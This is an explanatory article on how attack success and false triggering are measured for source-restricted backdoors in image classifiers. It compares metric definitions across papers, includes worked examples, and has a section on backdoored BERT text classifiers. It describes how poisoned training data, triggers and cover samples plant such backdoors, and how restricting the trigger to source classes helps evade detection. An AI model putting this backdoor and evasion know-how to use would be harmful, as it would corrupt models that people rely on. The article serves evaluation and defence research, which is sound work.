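# Measuring attack success and false triggering for source-restricted classifier backdoors

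## What is a source-restricted backdoor, and what is there to measure?

A source-restricted backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in an image classifier. It makes the classifier give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing when an image carries a certain mark and belongs to a class the attacker has selected. The same mark should change nothing on images of any other class. Most backdoor research studies a simpler kind, whose mark works on every image. A single success percentage describes that kind fairly but is inadequate for the restricted kind, because the attacker also wants the mark to have no effect on other classes.

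An image classifier is a program, usually a deep neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. The network computes a score for each class on the list and returns the class with the highest score. Developers train it on images with known labels, adjusting its parameters to make its answers match those labels as closely as possible, and then check its accuracy on images not used in training.

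*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that an attacker who controls the training can produce a network that passes this check but still misclassifies inputs the attacker chooses. The attacker usually does this by adding altered images to the training data. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues), a project page of the US standards institute NIST, describes the standard case, in which the attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled as a speed-limit sign. The network learns to classify ordinary stop signs correctly and stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class. Gu and colleagues tried this outdoors by sticking a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and their network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A test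 on clean images gives little sign of the backdoor; in Gu and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, adding one raised the error on such images by at most 0.17 percentage points.

### Three payloads

The payload is the rule that fixes which wrong answer the trigger should produce for which class. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, write it as a function φ from the true class to the attacker's label. If x is an image of class y and x′ is the same image with the trigger added, the attacker wants a model f with f(x) = y and f(x′) = φ(y). The payloads differ only in φ:

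- All-to-one: φ(y) = t for every class y, where t is the target class.
- All-to-all: each class has its own target, most often the next class on the list, so that φ(y) = (y + 1) mod K for K classes numbered from 0.
- Source-restricted: φ(y) = t if y is a source class, and φ(y) = y otherwise.

Suppose a company has a face recogniser at its door, and the trigger is a pair of glasses with an odd frame. With an all-to-one payload, the recogniser identifies anyone wearing the glasses as the CEO. With an all-to-all payload, it identifies each wearer as the next person on the staff list. In the source-restricted case, which comes from *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the trigger makes the system identify one corrupt administrator as the CEO, but the system still identifies everyone else correctly when they wear it. The administrator is the source class, the CEO is the target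 class, and the rest of the staff are non-source classes.

Restricting a backdoor to certain source classes can make it harder to detect. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *CASSOCK* that when the trigger is an everyday object such as eyeglasses, an innocent employee with similar frames can accidentally set off an all-to-one backdoor and expose it. Many defences also search for a pattern that pushes every image to the same label, and a restricted trigger does not do this.

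The restriction also requires the network to learn a more complex rule. Gu and colleagues explain an ordinary backdoor as two networks side by side, one that classifies the sign and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer in which the trigger detector can override the classifier. In a source-restricted backdoor, the override must also depend on the class of the sign. Poisoning only images from the source class does not ensure that the network learns this dependence. In one of Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign models poisoned this way, the trigger sent more than half of all images to the target class. Attackers therefore usually add cover samples, which are triggered training images from non-source classes that keep their correct labels. These train the model not to change its prediction because of the trigger alone.

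A source-restricted backdoor can have several source classes. *T-Backdoor* (2026), a study of attacks on spiking neural networks, uses three. Its definition requires that triggered images from source classes go to the target and that triggered images from non-source classes keep their correct label. With only two classes, the restricted payload is the same as the all-to-one payload, because the only class other than the target is the source.

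Some definitions set no condition on triggered images from other classes. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) count a backdoor as successful if the trigger makes the model classify source-class inputs as the target class, and they require normal behaviour only on inputs without the trigger. Popovic and colleagues define their source-specific attack only by its effect on the victim class. Under such definitions, an all-to-one backdoor counts as source-specific because it has the required effect on the source class. Without a condition on the other classes, no test could refute the claim that a backdoor is restricted to its source class.

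### One payload, several names

"Source-specific" is probably the most common name for this payload. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, call it "label-specific" and call the source class the "victim class". A review, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), uses "class-specific". *CEPA* (2024) uses "one-to-one" for an attack with a single pair of source and target class. The other three names mean the same thing, except that they allow more than one source class. A backdoor whose trigger works on every class is called "source-agnostic", "class-agnostic" or "universal".

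"One-to-one" sometimes describes the training set rather than the payload. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) uses it to describe where the poisoned training images come from, which is one class in "one-to-one" poisoning and every class but the target in "many-to-one". As the traffic-sign model above shows, knowing where those images come from is not enough to establish how the trained model treats the trigger.

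Even the meaning of "target" varies between papers. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) uses "target class" for the class under attack, which nearly every other paper calls the source class, and "intended label" for the label the attacker wants. This matches usage in the neighbouring field of data poisoning, where the "target" is the image to be misclassified.

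The worst confusion is between "source-specific" and "sample-specific". An attack can be either, both or neither. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, call an attack sample-specific if any two different images carry different triggers. Their method hides a short text string in each image as faint noise that depends on the image. The definition concerns the trigger, not which classes of image it works on. Their own attack is all-to-one, meaning that it aims for the target label regardless of the image's true class.

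Both terms are abbreviated as SSBA. Li and colleagues use it for "sample-specific backdoor attack", as do Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, while *CASSOCK* uses it for "source-specific backdoor attack". Confusing the two can cause errors when collecting results from the literature. For example, *SoK* (2023), an evaluation of trigger designs, reports a top success rate of 90% for "SSBA", but this is the sample-specific attack, so the figure is not evidence about source-restricted backdoors.

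Popovic and colleagues use "sample-agnostic" for the all-to-one payload, whereas Li and colleagues use it for a trigger that stays the same from image to image. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK*, do separate the two distinctions, but their definition of the source-based one uses "source-agnostic" for both sides, evidently by a slip. They list the lack of standard terminology among the field's open problems. It is safest to ignore an attack's label and check whether the trigger changes with the image and which true classes it is supposed to affect.

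### Six cells

A small grid covers everything the attacker wants from a source-restricted backdoor. Its rows group the test images by true class (source, non-source or target), and its two columns hold the model's predictions for each image without and with the trigger.

| True class of the image | Answer the attacker wants without the trigger | Answer the attacker wants with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
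| Source (the administrator) | Correct class | Target class |
| Non-source (other staff) | Correct class | Correct class |
| Target (the CEO) | Correct class, which is the target | Correct class, which is the target |

The column without the trigger matters because the backdoor has to stay hidden. Gu and colleagues assume that the customer tests the delivered model on private images and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a threshold, so the attacker has to preserve accuracy on all three groups.

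With the trigger present, the source cell shows whether the attack works and the non-source cell shows whether the restriction holds. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. If the trigger makes the model classify the administrator as the CEO every time, but also does this for half the staff, the backdoor works but isn't source-restricted. If the trigger doesn't make the model classify anyone as the CEO, the restriction holds perfectly but the attack fails.

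In the target cell, the CEO wears the odd glasses, and the correct label and the attacker's intended label are both "CEO". A harmless model would also score high in this cell, so a high score provides almost no evidence about the trigger.

Papers do not always fill in the whole grid, and this has been true since the earliest work on backdoors. For the stop-sign attack with the yellow square, Gu and colleagues report clean-image accuracy of 87.8% for stop signs, 82.9% for speed-limit signs and 93.3% for warning signs, and they report that the model read 90.3% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. These results fill four of the six cells. The other two, for warning signs and speed-limit signs with the trigger, are marked "N/A" in their table. The published numbers therefore don't show whether the model would also have read a warning sign with a yellow square as a speed limit, and they fit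 an all-to-one backdoor as well as a source-restricted one. This is not an error, because Gu and colleagues never claimed that the trigger would leave warning signs unaffected, but a paper that does make this claim needs to report how the model classifies warning signs with the trigger.

### The triggered response table

Six cells are enough to state the attacker's aims but too coarse for measurement, because "non-source" may cover eight classes or several hundred, and the trigger may affect them differently. A triggered response table is more detailed. It has one row for each true class and one column for each label the model can give, and each entry is the share of that class's triggered images that receive that label. It is a confusion matrix, the standard table of true against predicted classes, computed on triggered images instead of clean ones.

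*Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) includes a confusion matrix for an all-to-all attack on recordings of people's gait. That dataset has two labels, so the matrix has only four entries. A ten-class model needs a hundred, though three columns are enough for most purposes: images classified as the target, images classified as their own class, and images classified as anything else.

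The last of these columns is included because a trigger can cause mistakes unrelated to a backdoor, for example by covering part of the image. When Gu and colleagues tested an honestly trained network on signs with the yellow square, average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. A table that records only right and wrong answers does not distinguish such mistakes from cases where the backdoor changed the label to the target.

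This example uses a made-up model with ten classes, numbered 0 to 9, and 1,000 test images per class. Class 1 is the source and class 0 is the target. The table shows what happens to the triggered images, as counts out of 1,000. The last column describes the same images without the trigger.

| True class | Role | Triggered: go to class 0 | Triggered: keep their own class | Triggered: go to another label | Clean: go to class 0 |
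|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Target | 980 | the same 980 | 20 | – |
| 1 | Source | 950 | 50 together with the next column | – | 10 |
| 2 | Non-source | 400 | 550 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 to 9, each | Non-source | 50 | 900 | 50 | 10 |

The attack fails on 50 images in the source row. The split of these images between class 1 and the remaining labels is unspecified because it affects neither the attack's success nor its side effects on other classes.

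The attacker did not choose class 2 as a source, yet the trigger sends 400 of its images to the target, compared with 50 in each of the seven other non-source classes. In the face recogniser, this could happen if class 2 were a colleague who looks a good deal like the administrator. The final column gives a baseline for the 50 images in each of classes 3 to 9, since ten images in each of these classes go to class 0 through ordinary mistakes when no trigger is present.

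Computing a rate from these counts requires choosing which rows to add up and what total to divide by. These choices differ across published papers, including for the attack success rate.

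## Which test inputs should attack success rate be computed on?

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs to which a model gives the attacker's chosen label. This definition doesn't specify which true classes the inputs come from. The choice of classes hardly matters for an all-to-one backdoor that works well, because the trigger sends nearly everything to the target, but it changes the ten-class model's ASR above from 9.5% to 95.0%. ASR matches the attacker's aim when it is computed only on images from the source classes, with a separate false trigger rate for the classes where the trigger should do nothing. Many published definitions of ASR count other images.

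### Six definitions applied to one model

Let n(c) be the number of triggered test images whose true class is c. Of these, let h(c) be the number that the model assigns to the target class t, and k(c) the number that it assigns to c. In the example, class 1 is the only source class, t is class 0, and n(c) is 1,000 for every class. The model assigns 980 + 950 + 400 + 7 × 50 = 2,680 triggered images to the target class, and 1,700 of these come from other classes.

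| Score | Calculation | Example model |
|---|---|---|
| Source ASR | Σ h(c) ÷ Σ n(c), both over the source classes | 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95.0% |
| All-input ASR | Σ h(c) ÷ Σ n(c), both over all classes | 2,680 ÷ 10,000 = 26.8% |
| Non-target ASR | Σ h(c) ÷ Σ n(c), both over all classes except t | 1,700 ÷ 9,000 = 18.9% |
| Non-target hits over all inputs | Σ h(c) over all classes except t ÷ Σ n(c) over all classes | 1,700 ÷ 10,000 = 17.0% |
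| Source hits over all inputs | Σ h(c) over the source classes ÷ Σ n(c) over all classes | 950 ÷ 10,000 = 9.5% |
| Intended-output rate | (Σ h(c) over the source classes + Σ k(c) over the rest) ÷ Σ n(c) over all classes | 8,780 ÷ 10,000 = 87.8% |

The intended-output rate counts an image as a success if the model gives the output the attacker wants for that image's class, so a non-source image counts as a success if the model still predicts its label.

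A loose definition can fit several of these rows. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) defines ASR as the percentage of backdoor instances that the model classifies as the target label, regardless of their true class. However, when the same paper measures how often a wrong trigger works, it does not count images that truly belong to the target class as successes. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) defines ASR as "the fraction of triggered inputs misclassified as the target t". The word "misclassified" excludes target-class images from the numerator, but the definition does not specify whether the denominator includes them, so the example model could score 18.9% or 17.0%.

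These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what a perfect attack would score. The next table adds three hypothetical models that make no errors except those caused by a backdoor. One has a perfect source-restricted backdoor, one has a perfect all-to-one backdoor, and one ignores the trigger.

| Score | Example model | Perfect source-restricted | Perfect all-to-one | Ignores the trigger |
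|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source ASR | 95.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| All-input ASR | 26.8% | 20% | 100% | 10% |
| Non-target ASR | 18.9% | 11.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Non-target hits over all inputs | 17.0% | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Source hits over all inputs | 9.5% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Intended-output rate | 87.8% | 100% | 20% | 90% |

Source ASR is 0% if the trigger never works and 100% if it always does. It can't distinguish a source-restricted backdoor from an all-to-one backdoor, so the false trigger rate is also needed.

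Non-target ASR mixes the two questions. The example model scores higher than the perfect source-restricted one only because its trigger leaks into other classes. A model whose trigger never worked on class 1 but sent 21.25% of the images in classes 2 to 9 to the target would also score 18.9%. Common ASR thresholds are also unsuitable here. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* expects a successful backdoor to have an ASR above 50%, and Popovic and colleagues write that most attacks require more than 95%. With ten classes and one source, a perfect source-restricted backdoor has a non-target ASR of 11.1%, which is below both thresholds.

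The intended-output rate, which follows directly from the payload φ, can be high even when the backdoor fails completely. Nine of the ten classes require no change of label, so a model unaffected by the trigger scores 90%, which is better than the example model with its working backdoor. With 100 classes and one source, such a model would score 99%.

Computing attack success rate only on source images makes the estimate less precise because there are fewer images. With 1,000 images, a measured rate of 95% has a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. CIFAR-100, a common dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, has only 100 test images per class, so the error is about 4 points. Evaluators can use more source images or state the uncertainty. Adding images from other classes also makes the estimate more precise, but it no longer measures attack success on source images.

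When a backdoor has several source classes, source ASR can be computed by pooling their images or by averaging the class rates. Suppose the trigger works on all 100 test images of one source class and on 450 of the 900 images of another. Pooling gives a source ASR of 55%, while averaging gives 75%. The formula above uses pooling, so a paper that reports the average should label it as one.

### Images that already belong to the target class

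Even papers that study only all-to-one backdoors differ on whether to include triggered images from the target class. All-input ASR counts such an image as a success whenever the model classifies it correctly, even though the trigger did not change the prediction.

The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Take K classes with equal numbers of test images, let A be the non-target ASR, and suppose that every triggered target image keeps its label. Out of every K triggered images, one comes from the target class and always counts as a success. The other K − 1 succeed at the rate A. Therefore

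all-input ASR = ((K − 1)A + 1) / K = A + (1 − A)/K.

Including the target class thus adds (1 − A)/K. This table gives the addition in percentage points:

| Number of classes | Non-target ASR 95% | Non-target ASR 50% | Non-target ASR 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 43 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If only a share r of the target images keep their label, the addition is (r − A)/K. In the example r is 98%, so the addition is (98 − 18.9)/10 = 7.9 points, which is the gap between 18.9% and 26.8%. If the classes differ in size, the target's share of the test set replaces 1/K.

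Including target-class inputs raises ASR most when the trigger does nothing, so the choice of inputs matters most after a defence has worked. If a defence completely removes a backdoor from a ten-class model, non-target ASR falls to about zero, but all-input ASR stays at about 10%, which a reader could misread as one trigger in ten still working. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey that compares methods for removing backdoors, leaves target-class test images out of its ASR. Its three datasets have 10, 43 and 200 classes, so including those images would also have made the ASR that remains after complete removal different for each dataset.

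With two classes, the effect is large enough to distort a comparison between attacks. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in general-purpose models that other developers would adapt to their own tasks. They define the ASR for a class as the share of instances from other classes that are misclassified as that class. On a task that involved telling "give way" signs from "keep right" signs, with "keep right" as the target and a network called VGGNet, an older attack reached an ASR of 4.0% and their own reached 100.0%. If the two signs were equally common in the test set and triggered "keep right" signs were still classified as "keep right", all-input ASR would be 52.0% for the older attack and still 100.0% for theirs.

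### DeBackdoor's case for keeping them

In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic and colleagues include target-class images when they compute ASR. They are among the few to explain this choice, which keeps the denominator the same across classes. They add that including these images changes ASR only slightly, especially when ASR is close to 100%.

The formula above supports the second point for high scores. *DeBackdoor* searches for a trigger that pushes a model's answers to some target, and by default it flags the model if the best trigger scores above 95%. With ten balanced classes, an all-input ASR of 95% corresponds to a non-target ASR of 94.4%, so choosing one measure over the other would change hardly any verdicts.

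Including target-class images inflates low scores more than high ones. The search uses a smoothed version of ASR that also sums over all the clean images in the batch. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the triggers it found scored 15.8% on average on models without a backdoor and 75.0% on models with an all-to-one backdoor. If the images were spread evenly over the classes and the target-class images kept their label, about ten points of each score came from the target class. Without those images, the scores would be about 6.4% and 72.2%. The method still separates the two groups easily, but more than half of the clean models' score would come from images that were already in the target class.

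A constant denominator, meant to make scores for different targets comparable, is a weaker reason to keep the target images. If all classes have the same number of test images, leaving out the target class gives the same denominator whichever class is the target (9,000 in the example). The denominators differ only when the classes differ in size, and a percentage already allows for that. Keeping the target images in such a dataset makes the floor vary, because a trigger that does nothing scores 1% if the target class makes up 1% of the test set and 6% if it makes up 6%. This makes scores for different targets harder to compare.

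Unlike the earlier *DeBackdoor*, which Ting Yu also co-wrote, *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) computes ASR on non-target inputs only. The paper studies attackers who deliberately weaken a backdoor to escape detection, and it defines a low-ASR backdoor as one whose ASR is above zero and below a chosen limit. This subject almost requires excluding target-class inputs, because with ten balanced classes an all-input ASR would stay near 10% however much the attacker weakened the backdoor.

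Popovic and colleagues publish no ASR for source-specific attacks, which they call "One2One". They report how often their method detects the backdoored models and how often it wrongly flags clean ones (88% and 4% for patch triggers on CIFAR-10). Their ASR formula does not determine which test inputs to use, because it compares each prediction with φ(y), which they specify only for the victim class. The example model scores 26.8% if φ sends every class to the target, 87.8% if φ leaves the other classes unchanged, and 95.0% if the test set contains only the victim class.

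They come closest to source ASR in their treatment of all-to-all attacks. For each pair of classes s and t, they use only images from s to search for a trigger that sends those images to t. The denominator therefore contains only images that the trigger should affect. The same procedure would suit a source-restricted backdoor with one source class.

### A numerator and a denominator that do not match

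*Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses non-target hits over all inputs, the score that is 17.0% in the example. The attack is unusual because its trigger is quantisation of the model by a developer, which means storing the parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory, rather than a mark on the image. The paper counts an image as a success if its true class is not the target and the model assigns it to the target after quantisation but not before, then divides the number of successes by the size of the whole test set.

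Under this formula, a perfect attack on ten balanced classes scores 90%, because target-class images count in the denominator but never in the numerator. Yet Wang and colleagues report 99.21% for one network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in ten classes of roughly equal size. Their experiment on detecting faked videos has two classes, so the highest possible score for each target is the other class's share of the test set, and the two maximum scores add up to 100%. The scores they report for one network, 98.47% with "real" as the target and 83.51% with "fake", add up to 181.98%. Wang and colleagues cannot have used the published formula to compute the scores in either experiment.

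A comparison with two other columns in their results suggests what happened. These are some of the figures for target class 0:

| Network and dataset | Accuracy before quantisation | Share of all inputs assigned to the target afterwards | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MNIST | 99.26% | 100.00% | 99.21% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 96.74% | 100.00% | 96.63% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.84% | 100.00% | 85.24% |
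| ViT, TinyImageNet | 77.71% | 100.00% | 77.64% |
| AlexNet, TinyImageNet | 58.16% | 97.75% | 56.38% |

In four of these rows the quantised model assigns every image to the target, so the attack could not have worked better. Yet the reported ASR follows the model's accuracy before quantisation. The most likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the model had classified the image correctly before quantisation, but divided by the number of all non-target images, including those it had misclassified. This is an inference from the figures, but it fits all five rows.

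The scoring rule affects their conclusions. They find that the attack weakens as datasets become more complex, and that better networks seem more vulnerable to it. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes, the ASR is 21 points higher for ViT than for AlexNet. But the shares of inputs that the two quantised models assign to the target differ by only about two points, so most of the apparent difference in vulnerability is due to a difference in ordinary accuracy.

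Results in the same paper also confirm the calculation about target-class images. When Wang and colleagues quantised a CIFAR-10 model with a different method from the one used in training, the backdoor sometimes failed to activate. In one such case, the model assigned 10.09% of all inputs to the target class, while the reported ASR was 0.09%. The formula gives the same ten-point gap for ten classes and a trigger that has no effect.

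### Images that the model misclassified without the trigger

It is useful to check the model's answer before adding the trigger, because if the model already takes an image of the administrator for the CEO, the same answer with the glasses on is no evidence that the glasses matter. In the example, ten clean images of class 1 go to class 0. Suppose the same ten also go there with the trigger. Removing them from the numerator alone lowers the rate from 95.0% to 940 ÷ 1,000 = 94.0%, and removing them from both the numerator and the denominator gives 940 ÷ 990 = 94.9%. The correction matters more when the rate is low. For classes 3 to 9, where 50 triggered images in each class go to the target, either method lowers the rate by about a fifth, from 5.0% to about 4.0%.

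A stricter rule excludes every image that the model misclassified. Removing those images from both the numerator and the denominator gives the fraction of correctly classified images that the trigger sends to the target. If they are removed only from the numerator, as seems to have happened in the quantisation study, the score can never exceed clean accuracy.

Other papers have selected test images by whether the attack succeeded on them. *RAB* (2020), which proposes a training method with a mathematical guarantee against backdoors, tested defended models only on triggered images for which the attack had succeeded against an ordinarily trained model. The ordinary model therefore classifies none of these images correctly, whether the attack works on 95% of triggered images or 30%. This selection focuses the test on images the defence needs to repair, but it hides how often the attack originally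 worked and excludes any triggered image that only the defended model assigns to the target class.

The numerator can also be limited to confident predictions. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* counts a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85, because a face recogniser at a door would normally reject an uncertain match. It drops this condition when it measures success with a wrong trigger. The threshold makes real successes harder to obtain, and dropping it makes accidental ones easier, so both choices work against the attacker.

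Ordinary classification errors matter most for all-to-all backdoors, because the network has to recognise an image's class before it can output the next one. With an all-to-one payload, it can send an image to the target without recognising what it shows. If a network with an all-to-all backdoor mistakes a 3 for a 5, it will probably output 6 when the trigger is present, while the attacker wanted 4. A backdoor that always shifts the model's own prediction by one class therefore has an ASR equal to the model's clean accuracy.

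This ceiling can be low. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports clean accuracies of 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet for the same network trained without a backdoor. If an all-to-all backdoor shifted every answer of the Tiny ImageNet model, its ASR would be 57.81%, whereas an all-to-one backdoor could reach 100%. In principle, a network could exceed this limit by learning to respond to the trigger in some other way. Computing ASR only on images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger largely removes this limit.

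A source-restricted backdoor has a milder form of the same limit. If the model does not recognise the administrator in a photograph, a backdoor that depends on the class should not be expected to fire. Such recognition errors can therefore lower the source ASR somewhat below 100%, and reporting the conditional rate as well would show whether they did.

### Subtracting what a clean model does

A trigger can also push inputs towards the target in a model that has no backdoor. Checking the backdoored model's answers on clean inputs does not reveal this, because the cause is the trigger itself. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, raised the problem for programs that classify text. They trained one model on clean data and another on poisoned data, tested both on the same triggered sentences, and called the gap the attack success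 rate difference:

ASRD = |ASR of the poisoned model − ASR of the clean model|.

Some of the tested triggers were inserted words. In one attack the trigger was a certain grammatical structure, and in another it was a certain writing style, such as that of poetry. Both of these attacks rewrite the sentence to add the trigger. The results below are for SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and a collection of hate speech. BERT and LSTM are two kinds of language model.

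| Trigger | Data and model | ASR, clean model | ASR, poisoned model | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | SST-2, BERT | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
| Grammatical structure | SST-2, BERT | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Grammatical structure | SST-2, LSTM | 47.59% | 93.08% | 45.49 |
| Poetic style | SST-2, BERT | 79.45% | 93.35% | 13.90 |
| Poetic style | Hate speech, BERT | 88.55% | 90.04% | 1.49 |

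All five poisoned models have an ASR of at least 90%. In the last row, ASR was nearly as high without poisoning. Because the backdoor added so little, Shen and colleagues did not use the hate-speech data to test defences. They found two causes of high ASR without poisoning. Some rewritten sentences were so unlike the training data that the clean model misclassified them; by their measure, this applied to 21.1% of the poetic test sentences from SST-2. In other sentences, the rewriting had changed the meaning, making the attacker's label correct.

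The test set evidently left out target-class sentences, because the baseline ASR is only 8.92%. SST-2 has two classes of similar size, so a clean model that recognised most target-class sentences would have had an ASR of around 50% on all inputs.

Had it kept them, ASRD would have corrected only part of the problem. With K equal classes, and target inputs that keep their label in both models, the added terms combine to give

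difference in all-input ASR = (K − 1)/K × difference in non-target ASR.

ASRD removes the floor but also shrinks the range of possible scores, by a tenth for ten classes and by half for two. Its absolute value is another flaw, because an attack would score positive even if the clean model classified more triggered inputs as the target class than the poisoned model did. A signed difference avoids this.

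For image classifiers with a small patch as the trigger, the baseline is usually lower. For example, the errors that the yellow square caused in Gu and colleagues' honestly trained network would raise the baseline only if the network misclassified the images as the target class. A trigger that alters the whole image could raise the baseline more. For a source-restricted backdoor, both models should be tested on source-class images, since an honest network may confuse one class with the target much more often than another.

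### What the toolkits compute

Researchers often take attacks and scoring code from a shared toolkit, so a convention in the toolkit can spread to every study that uses it. *BackdoorBench* contains 20 attacks and 32 defences. Wu and colleagues define its ASR as the share of poisoned samples classified as the target class, and its robust accuracy as the share classified as their original class. The definitions do not mention target-class images, but they come with the rule that ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 1.

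For an all-to-one attack, this rule is guaranteed to hold only if target-class images are excluded. Otherwise, a triggered target-class image that is still classified correctly counts towards both ASR and robust accuracy. If every prediction of the target class counts as a success, the example model breaks the rule when all ten classes are included. Its ASR is 26.8% and its robust accuracy is at least 78.3%, which add up to at least 105.1%. Without the target class, its ASR is 18.9% and its robust accuracy is at most 76.7%, so the rule holds. *BackdoorBench* therefore appears to use non-target inputs for all-to-one attacks.

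One of the 20 attacks is TaCT, the source-restricted attack of Tang and colleagues. *BackdoorBench* classifies attacks by what the attacker controls, what the trigger looks like and whether the poisoned images keep their correct labels, but not by which classes the trigger should work on. Its definition of ASR makes no exception for TaCT. Readers still have to check whether an ASR reported for TaCT covers only source images or all non-target images. With ten classes and one source class, a perfect attack would score 100% on source images and 11.1% on all non-target images.

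The choice also carries over into measures built on ASR. Wu and colleagues use a defence effectiveness rate, which rewards a fall in ASR and subtracts any loss of clean accuracy:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2.

A defence that changes nothing has a DER of 0.5. If a defence removes the example backdoor entirely without reducing clean accuracy, its DER is 0.975 when ASR means source ASR, 0.594 when it means non-target ASR, and 0.548 when it means source hits over all inputs. Under the last definition, this defence scores barely higher than one that does nothing.

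Readers can check such cases if they have the model and the triggered images. Wu and colleagues offer poisoned test data and trained models for download, and their analysis tools include a confusion matrix. *BackdoorBox* (2023), a Python toolkit for attacks and defences, also lets users extract the poisoned dataset and the attacked model. Users can then count the predictions for each true class and calculate any of the six scores.

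## What should count as a false trigger?

The claim that a backdoor is restricted to its source classes depends on its false trigger rate (FTR), the share of triggered non-source inputs that the model assigns to the target class. In the ten-class example, classes 2 to 9 are the non-source classes, and the trigger sends 400 + 7 × 50 = 750 of their 8,000 images to class 0. The FTR is therefore 9.4%. Small changes to this calculation give results between 5% and 40%.

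| What the rate counts | Calculation | Example model | Perfect source-restricted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target hits on non-source inputs | 750 ÷ 8,000 | 9.4% | 0% |
| Any error on non-source inputs | 1,150 ÷ 8,000 | 14.4% | 0% |
| Target hits on everything outside the source class | 1,730 ÷ 9,000 | 19.2% | 11.1% |
| Target hits beyond those on clean inputs | (750 − 80) ÷ 8,000 | 8.4 points | 0 points |
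| Target hits in the worst non-source class | 400 ÷ 1,000 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Target hits in classes that supplied cover samples | 350 ÷ 7,000 | 5.0% | 0% |

The last row is for an attacker who took cover samples from classes 3 to 9 but not from class 2. A model that ignores the trigger and makes no other errors would get the same scores as the perfect backdoor, so an FTR is informative only alongside a source ASR.

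### Target hits or any error

The payload requires a non-source image to keep its own class, so strictly speaking every wrong answer on such an image is a failure. Counting them all adds the 400 images in classes 2 to 9 that the classifier assigns to some third label, which raises the rate to 14.4%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has reason to care about this rate, because any wrong answer may make a user suspicious.

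The any-error rate is poor evidence of a leaking backdoor. Gu and colleagues' honestly trained network had an average error rate of 18% on signs with the yellow square, higher than the example model's 14.4%. A hit on the target label is more specific evidence, because few accidental errors land on one particular label when there are many. It makes sense to count only target hits as false triggers and report other errors in a separate column.

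Some payloads have no target label to look for. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) attacks object detectors, which locate and label the things in a picture. The trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. In one version the detector labels the person a stop sign, and in another it fails to report the person. The paper's "false trigger rate" is the share of video frames without a valid trigger in which the attack happens anyway. For the version in which the person disappears, this rate averages 0.47% on one detector and 1.62% on another. A false disappearance looks the same as an ordinary missed detection, so these rates may include people whom a clean detector would also have missed. Running a clean detector on the same frames would show how many.

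### What "all other classes" includes

The count of false triggers should exclude images of the target class, class 0. When the model labels a triggered image of class 0 correctly, it gives the answer that both its owner and the attacker want. If "non-source" is read as "everything outside the source class", the 980 such images count as false triggers and the rate doubles to 19.2%.

With K classes of equal size and one source class, the target class makes up 1/(K − 1) of the inputs outside the source. If target images were counted in FTR, a perfect source-restricted backdoor would therefore have an FTR of 11.1% with ten classes, 2.4% with 43 and 0.5% with 200. Counting them makes a source-restricted attack look less selective, while the same mistake in ASR makes an all-to-one attack look more successful. With two classes, no images remain after excluding the source and target classes, so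 FTR is undefined, but counting target images would give 100%.

### Errors that the model makes without the trigger

The classifier mislabels ten clean images in each of classes 2 to 9 as class 0, a rate of 1.0%. Subtracting this rate from the false trigger rate (FTR) leaves the 8.4 percentage points that the trigger adds.

In *L-RED*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) build this comparison into their definition of collateral damage. A classifier suffers from collateral damage if it assigns test images from a class that is neither a source nor the target to the target class significantly more often when they carry the trigger than when they are clean. The higher the rate with the trigger, the more severe the damage to that class. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a network may learn the trigger independently of the source class, so that the trigger also works on images from other classes.

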